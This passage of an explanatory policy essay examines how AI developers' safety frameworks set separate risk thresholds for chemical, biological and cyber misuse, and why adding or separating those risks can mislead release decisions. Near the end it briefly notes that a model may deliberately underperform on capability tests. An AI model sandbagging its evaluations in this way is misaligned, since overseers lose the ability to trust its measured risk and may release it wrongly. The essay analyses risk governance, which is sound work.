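| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | One threshold, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons: enough help for attackers with low to medium resources to cause extra expected harm "at severe scale" | One threshold: enough help with high-impact attacks to cause extra expected harm "at severe scale" |
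| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Two thresholds: helping novices create known threats, and helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one (or doing all the work without people) | Two thresholds: removing the bottlenecks to large-scale operations, and attacking many hardened systems without human help |

Nobody can add these thresholds together, because each gives only a yes or a no. A model that falls just short of all of them gets the same result as one that comes nowhere near any. Google's wording refers to expected harm, which can be added, but the thresholds give no figure for "severe".

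Whether a model passes also depends on how broadly each risk category is defined. Anthropic's threshold covers chemical "and/or" biological weapons, so a model crosses it by giving enough help with either, and moderate help with both counts no more than moderate help with one. Suppose the limit is 1 on some scale of harm, and a model's risk is 0.7 in biology and 0.5 in chemistry. A company that treats the two as one category and adds the risks will reject the model, while a company that tests them separately will approve it.

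A domain without a threshold counts as zero in the total. In April 2026 OpenAI classed its GPT-5.5 as High, the lower of its two cyber thresholds, added safeguards and started a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the simulated company network described earlier, but it met no threshold because Anthropic had dropped the cyber category from its policy in February, though it still tests its models' cyber abilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) found other gaps. xAI had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold.

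The law does little to fill these gaps. California's SB 53 defines catastrophe by the size of a single incident, and Anterola and colleagues note that it penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, in that companies that sign it undertake to decide whether a model's overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. But the Code doesn't specify how to combine the risks, so a company could accept the overall risk simply because it had accepted each separate one.

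The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry and universities to discuss standard tiers of risk. One conclusion was that numerical tiers clarify the link between dangerous capabilities and expected harm, with structured qualitative judgement used where numbers fail. Adding up the risks would also require numbers first.

### Adding up cyberattacks

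Researchers outside the companies have come closer to a total, though only within cyber. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that Anterola and colleagues follow. This procedure divides a domain into scenarios, each with one type of attacker, one type of target and one method. For each scenario, experts estimate how many attackers there are, how many attempts they make, the chance of success and the damage. They do this first for a world without AI and then for AI models of increasing ability, measured by the hardest test problem each model can solve. A simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

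Murray and colleagues' lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 possible combinations for cyber alone. They reduced these to the nine models described earlier, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage, by favouring common kinds of attack and dropping unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates. The AI models available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine.

Nine scenarios don't add up to a total risk, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper. They wanted a "total risk" figure that a company could compare with its risk tolerance, but found that experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, so they chose depth over breadth. They also expect their method to underestimate risk where rare, enormous attacks cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling those attacks separately.

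Neither paper describes a way for attackers to move from one scenario to another. Each scenario has its own type of attacker and its own number of attackers. The cyber models include two pairs that match the same type of attacker with a small target and a large one, to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. But the published procedure has no step for removing a ransomware gang from the small-company count once it moves up to large companies.

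This can inflate a sum even within cyber. Suppose a hundred phishers each do $1 million of damage a year, and AI lets twenty of them switch to ransomware, where each does $5 million. Annual damage rises by $80 million, because the twenty add $100 million through ransomware but no longer do $20 million through phishing. An analyst who adds the two scenarios gets an increase of $100 million, because the phishing estimate still includes all hundred people.

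Murray and colleagues already have a tool that could prevent this. Within a scenario, an attacker may be able to smuggle out stolen data over the network or through an insider, but using both would risk exposure. The researchers represent this with a "CHOICE" gate, where taking one route rules out the other. The same kind of gate between scenarios, or between whole domains, would represent an attacker who can make only one attempt. The researchers also do not model how an attack's chance of success affects how many people try it, although they expect more people to try as the chance rises.

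Anterola and colleagues add up the extra harm from ten cyber pathways and estimate that publicly releasing a model like Mythos Preview would cause 68 billion dollars of extra harm a year. The largest pathway, stolen passwords and account takeover, contributes 19 billion. Even if all the attackers were flexible and always chose the most harmful pathway, the total would be at least 19 billion. That is far above the 1 billion reference point they take from SB 53, so adding the pathways together does not change their verdict on public release.

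How far the pathways share attackers could matter for more restricted releases. The researchers estimate that publishing the model's weights, so that anyone could run and alter it, would double the harm to 136 billion dollars, while limiting access to vetted customers would cut it to about 0.3 billion. A company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release gives them to bring the sum of the pathways below 1 billion. A cut to about 5 per cent would bring the largest pathway alone below 1 billion. Between those two levels, whether total harm is below 1 billion depends on that overlap in attackers. However, the researchers assumed the effect of each kind of access, and they say that only an independent audit could show whether real safeguards do as well.

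Errors in the inputs can be larger than any error from adding risks across domains. Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance that an AI-assisted intrusion into a large company succeeds in two ways. Tests on the simulated network give 60 per cent, while multiplying estimates for each stage gives 8.4 per cent, a sevenfold difference that they leave unresolved. By comparison, if attackers would choose only the most harmful of four domains, adding the risks of all four overstates the total at most fourfold.

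They never add biological risk to cyber risk, because they had too little evidence to estimate the biological risk. They also plan to measure biological harm in casualties, which avoids putting a price on a life.

### Letting one risk depend on another

Jackson and colleagues propose estimating AI risk with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows show which nodes depend on which. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, the analyst enters it at one node and recalculates the rest. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also recommends these networks, along with copulas, which are functions that describe how several uncertain quantities vary together.

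A network covering all four domains could contain one node for the attacker's type, either tied to one domain or flexible, and another for the domain the attacker picks. Arrows would run from the model's ability in each domain to the node for the attacker's choice. If the model became better at chemistry, the network would move some flexible attackers from biology to chemistry and count each of them once. These papers contain no such network. Jackson and colleagues cover only phishing, and Murray and colleagues built a separate network for each of their scenarios.

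The table for the attacker's choice is hard to fill in because it requires an estimate of the share of attackers who would switch. Studies of airport security, policing and suicide support estimates from very few to nearly all. A network would at least show which number the total depends on, so people could debate it.

A company could avoid the problem by asking experts to estimate the total directly. Murray and colleagues see some merit in broad questions, since experts answering narrow ones may each imagine a different attack, and the combined answer may describe no real attack. An expert asked about all misuse at once could allow for switching without modeling it, but nobody else could check how much switching the expert had assumed.

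American officials faced the same problem with terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security assessed biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear attacks separately, and also produced integrated assessments that compared them on a single scale. In 2008 a National Research Council committee criticised the biological assessment for treating terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, as chance events with fixed probabilities. The committee wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent opponents who adapt to defences.

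An analyst who uses fixed probabilities to divide a given number of attackers among several weapons avoids counting any attacker twice. But the probabilities stay the same when a weapon becomes harder to use, so an integrated assessment can have a sensible total and still be a poor guide to what to defend.

In 2012, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's assessments and found that the department needed to give its planners more specific guidance on how to use them. Similarly, a total risk estimate is useful to an AI company only if it has decided in advance what to do when the total gets too high.

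### When a mistake changes the decision

Suppose a company tolerates 1 unit of expected harm a year in any one domain and 2 units overall. It tests a new model in each of the four domains as though the other three did not exist, and estimates 0.8 units in each. The company would release the model if it judged each domain alone, but would hold it back if it added the estimates, which total 3.2. The right decision depends on how much of the risk comes from flexible attackers, whom this example assumes to be equally dangerous in every domain.

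| Share of each domain's risk from flexible attackers | Actual total | Right decision | Who gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | Hold back | A company that judges each domain alone |
| 30% | 2.5 | Hold back | A company that judges each domain alone |
| 70% | 1.5 | Release | A company that adds |
| All | 0.8 | Release | A company that adds |

The ranking of the two methods reverses when the flexible share reaches 50 per cent, and nobody knows the real share well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

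Wrongly releasing a model harms the victims of any attacks it enables. Wrongly holding it back deprives customers of its benefits and the company of revenue, so the company has a commercial reason to prefer judging each domain alone. Holding back also achieves less if a rival releases a similar model. OpenAI allows for this with "marginal risk", which takes other developers' behaviour into account. That is reasonable for any single release, but if every developer counts only its own small addition, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

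Often the company doesn't need to know the flexible share. If attackers choose the most harmful option they have, and help in one domain is no use in another, the total lies between the largest single-domain risk and the sum. The company can therefore hold a model back if any one domain's risk exceeds the overall limit, and release it if the sum is below that limit and no domain exceeds its own. If the four tests had each given 0.4, the sum would be 1.6 and the model would pass however the attackers behaved, but if biology alone had given 2.5, it would fail. Whether the risks add up affects the decision only when the overall limit lies between the largest risk and the sum.

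A regulator who wanted separate limits could set them so that together they limit the total, as aviation regulators do. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure condition which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators arrived at that figure by dividing a tolerable rate for all such failures, one in ten million flight hours, among an assumed hundred kinds of failure. In the example above, an overall limit of 2 would become 0.5 in each domain, and the model would fail all four tests. These limits are too strict if the domains share attackers, but the company can apply them without estimating the overlap.

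Even this approach fails if capabilities reinforce one another. In the earlier example of a two-step plan, help with either step alone raised the chance of success by 0.04, and help with both raised it by 0.24. If the overall limit is 0.1, the model passes each test separately and also passes when the company adds the two results for a total of 0.08, but its help with both steps contributes more than twice the limit. Murray and colleagues warn that a capability may be below the level of concern by itself but not in combination with another. A company can detect such combinations only by testing whole plans that cross domains.

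The biological threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose could also miss the danger from a model that helps attackers evade the authorities. The threshold would apply when a model had, for example, doubled the chance of a successful attack, but only if the improvement was concentrated in acquiring materials, preparing the agent or delivering it. Anterola and colleagues chose those stages because they are the current bottlenecks in biology. Their risk model treats evading the authorities as a separate stage, so help with it would not meet that condition. Yet secrecy is the obstacle that the four domains share most widely, so a model that helped with it would raise the risk in all of them at once.

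One flaw can also distort every test. Testers may not try hard enough to draw out what a model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh every other factor in their models once they include it, because such a flaw would lower all the estimates together. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the company's tests understate every risk tenfold. The expected harm in each domain is then 1.52 instead of 0.8, and a model that passed all four tests should have failed them all. The company might treat the four passes as independent evidence, even though one weakness in its testing could explain them all.

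### What it is worth to close one domain

A company that adds up the risks of separate domains will also overestimate the benefit of blocking all dangerous help in one of them, because flexible attackers move to another. Suppose each of the four domains carries a risk of 3, half from people tied to that domain and half from a single flexible group. The sum is 12, but the real total is 7.5, with 6 from the tied attackers and 1.5 from the flexible group. The company would expect blocking one domain to remove 3, but it would remove only 1.5. Blocking also stops some legitimate work, a loss equivalent to 1.8, so it would do more harm than good.

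A company that adds risks across domains expects blocking one domain to remove 3 units of risk, so it goes ahead. The block actually removes 1.5, which is less than its cost. Blocking all four domains is worthwhile, because it costs 7.2 and removes the whole 7.5 by leaving the flexible group no other domain to switch to. A company that considers only single closures might mistakenly block nothing, since each one costs more than it removes.

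The benefit of blocking all four depends on what other companies do. If a rival's model still helps the flexible group, the four closures together remove only the 6 that comes from tied attackers (assuming they don't use the rival's model), and are no longer worthwhile. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its measures will reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. With flexible attackers, similar protection is needed in every domain as well as at every company, because one developer's weak protection in one domain can undo much of what another developer achieves in a different domain.
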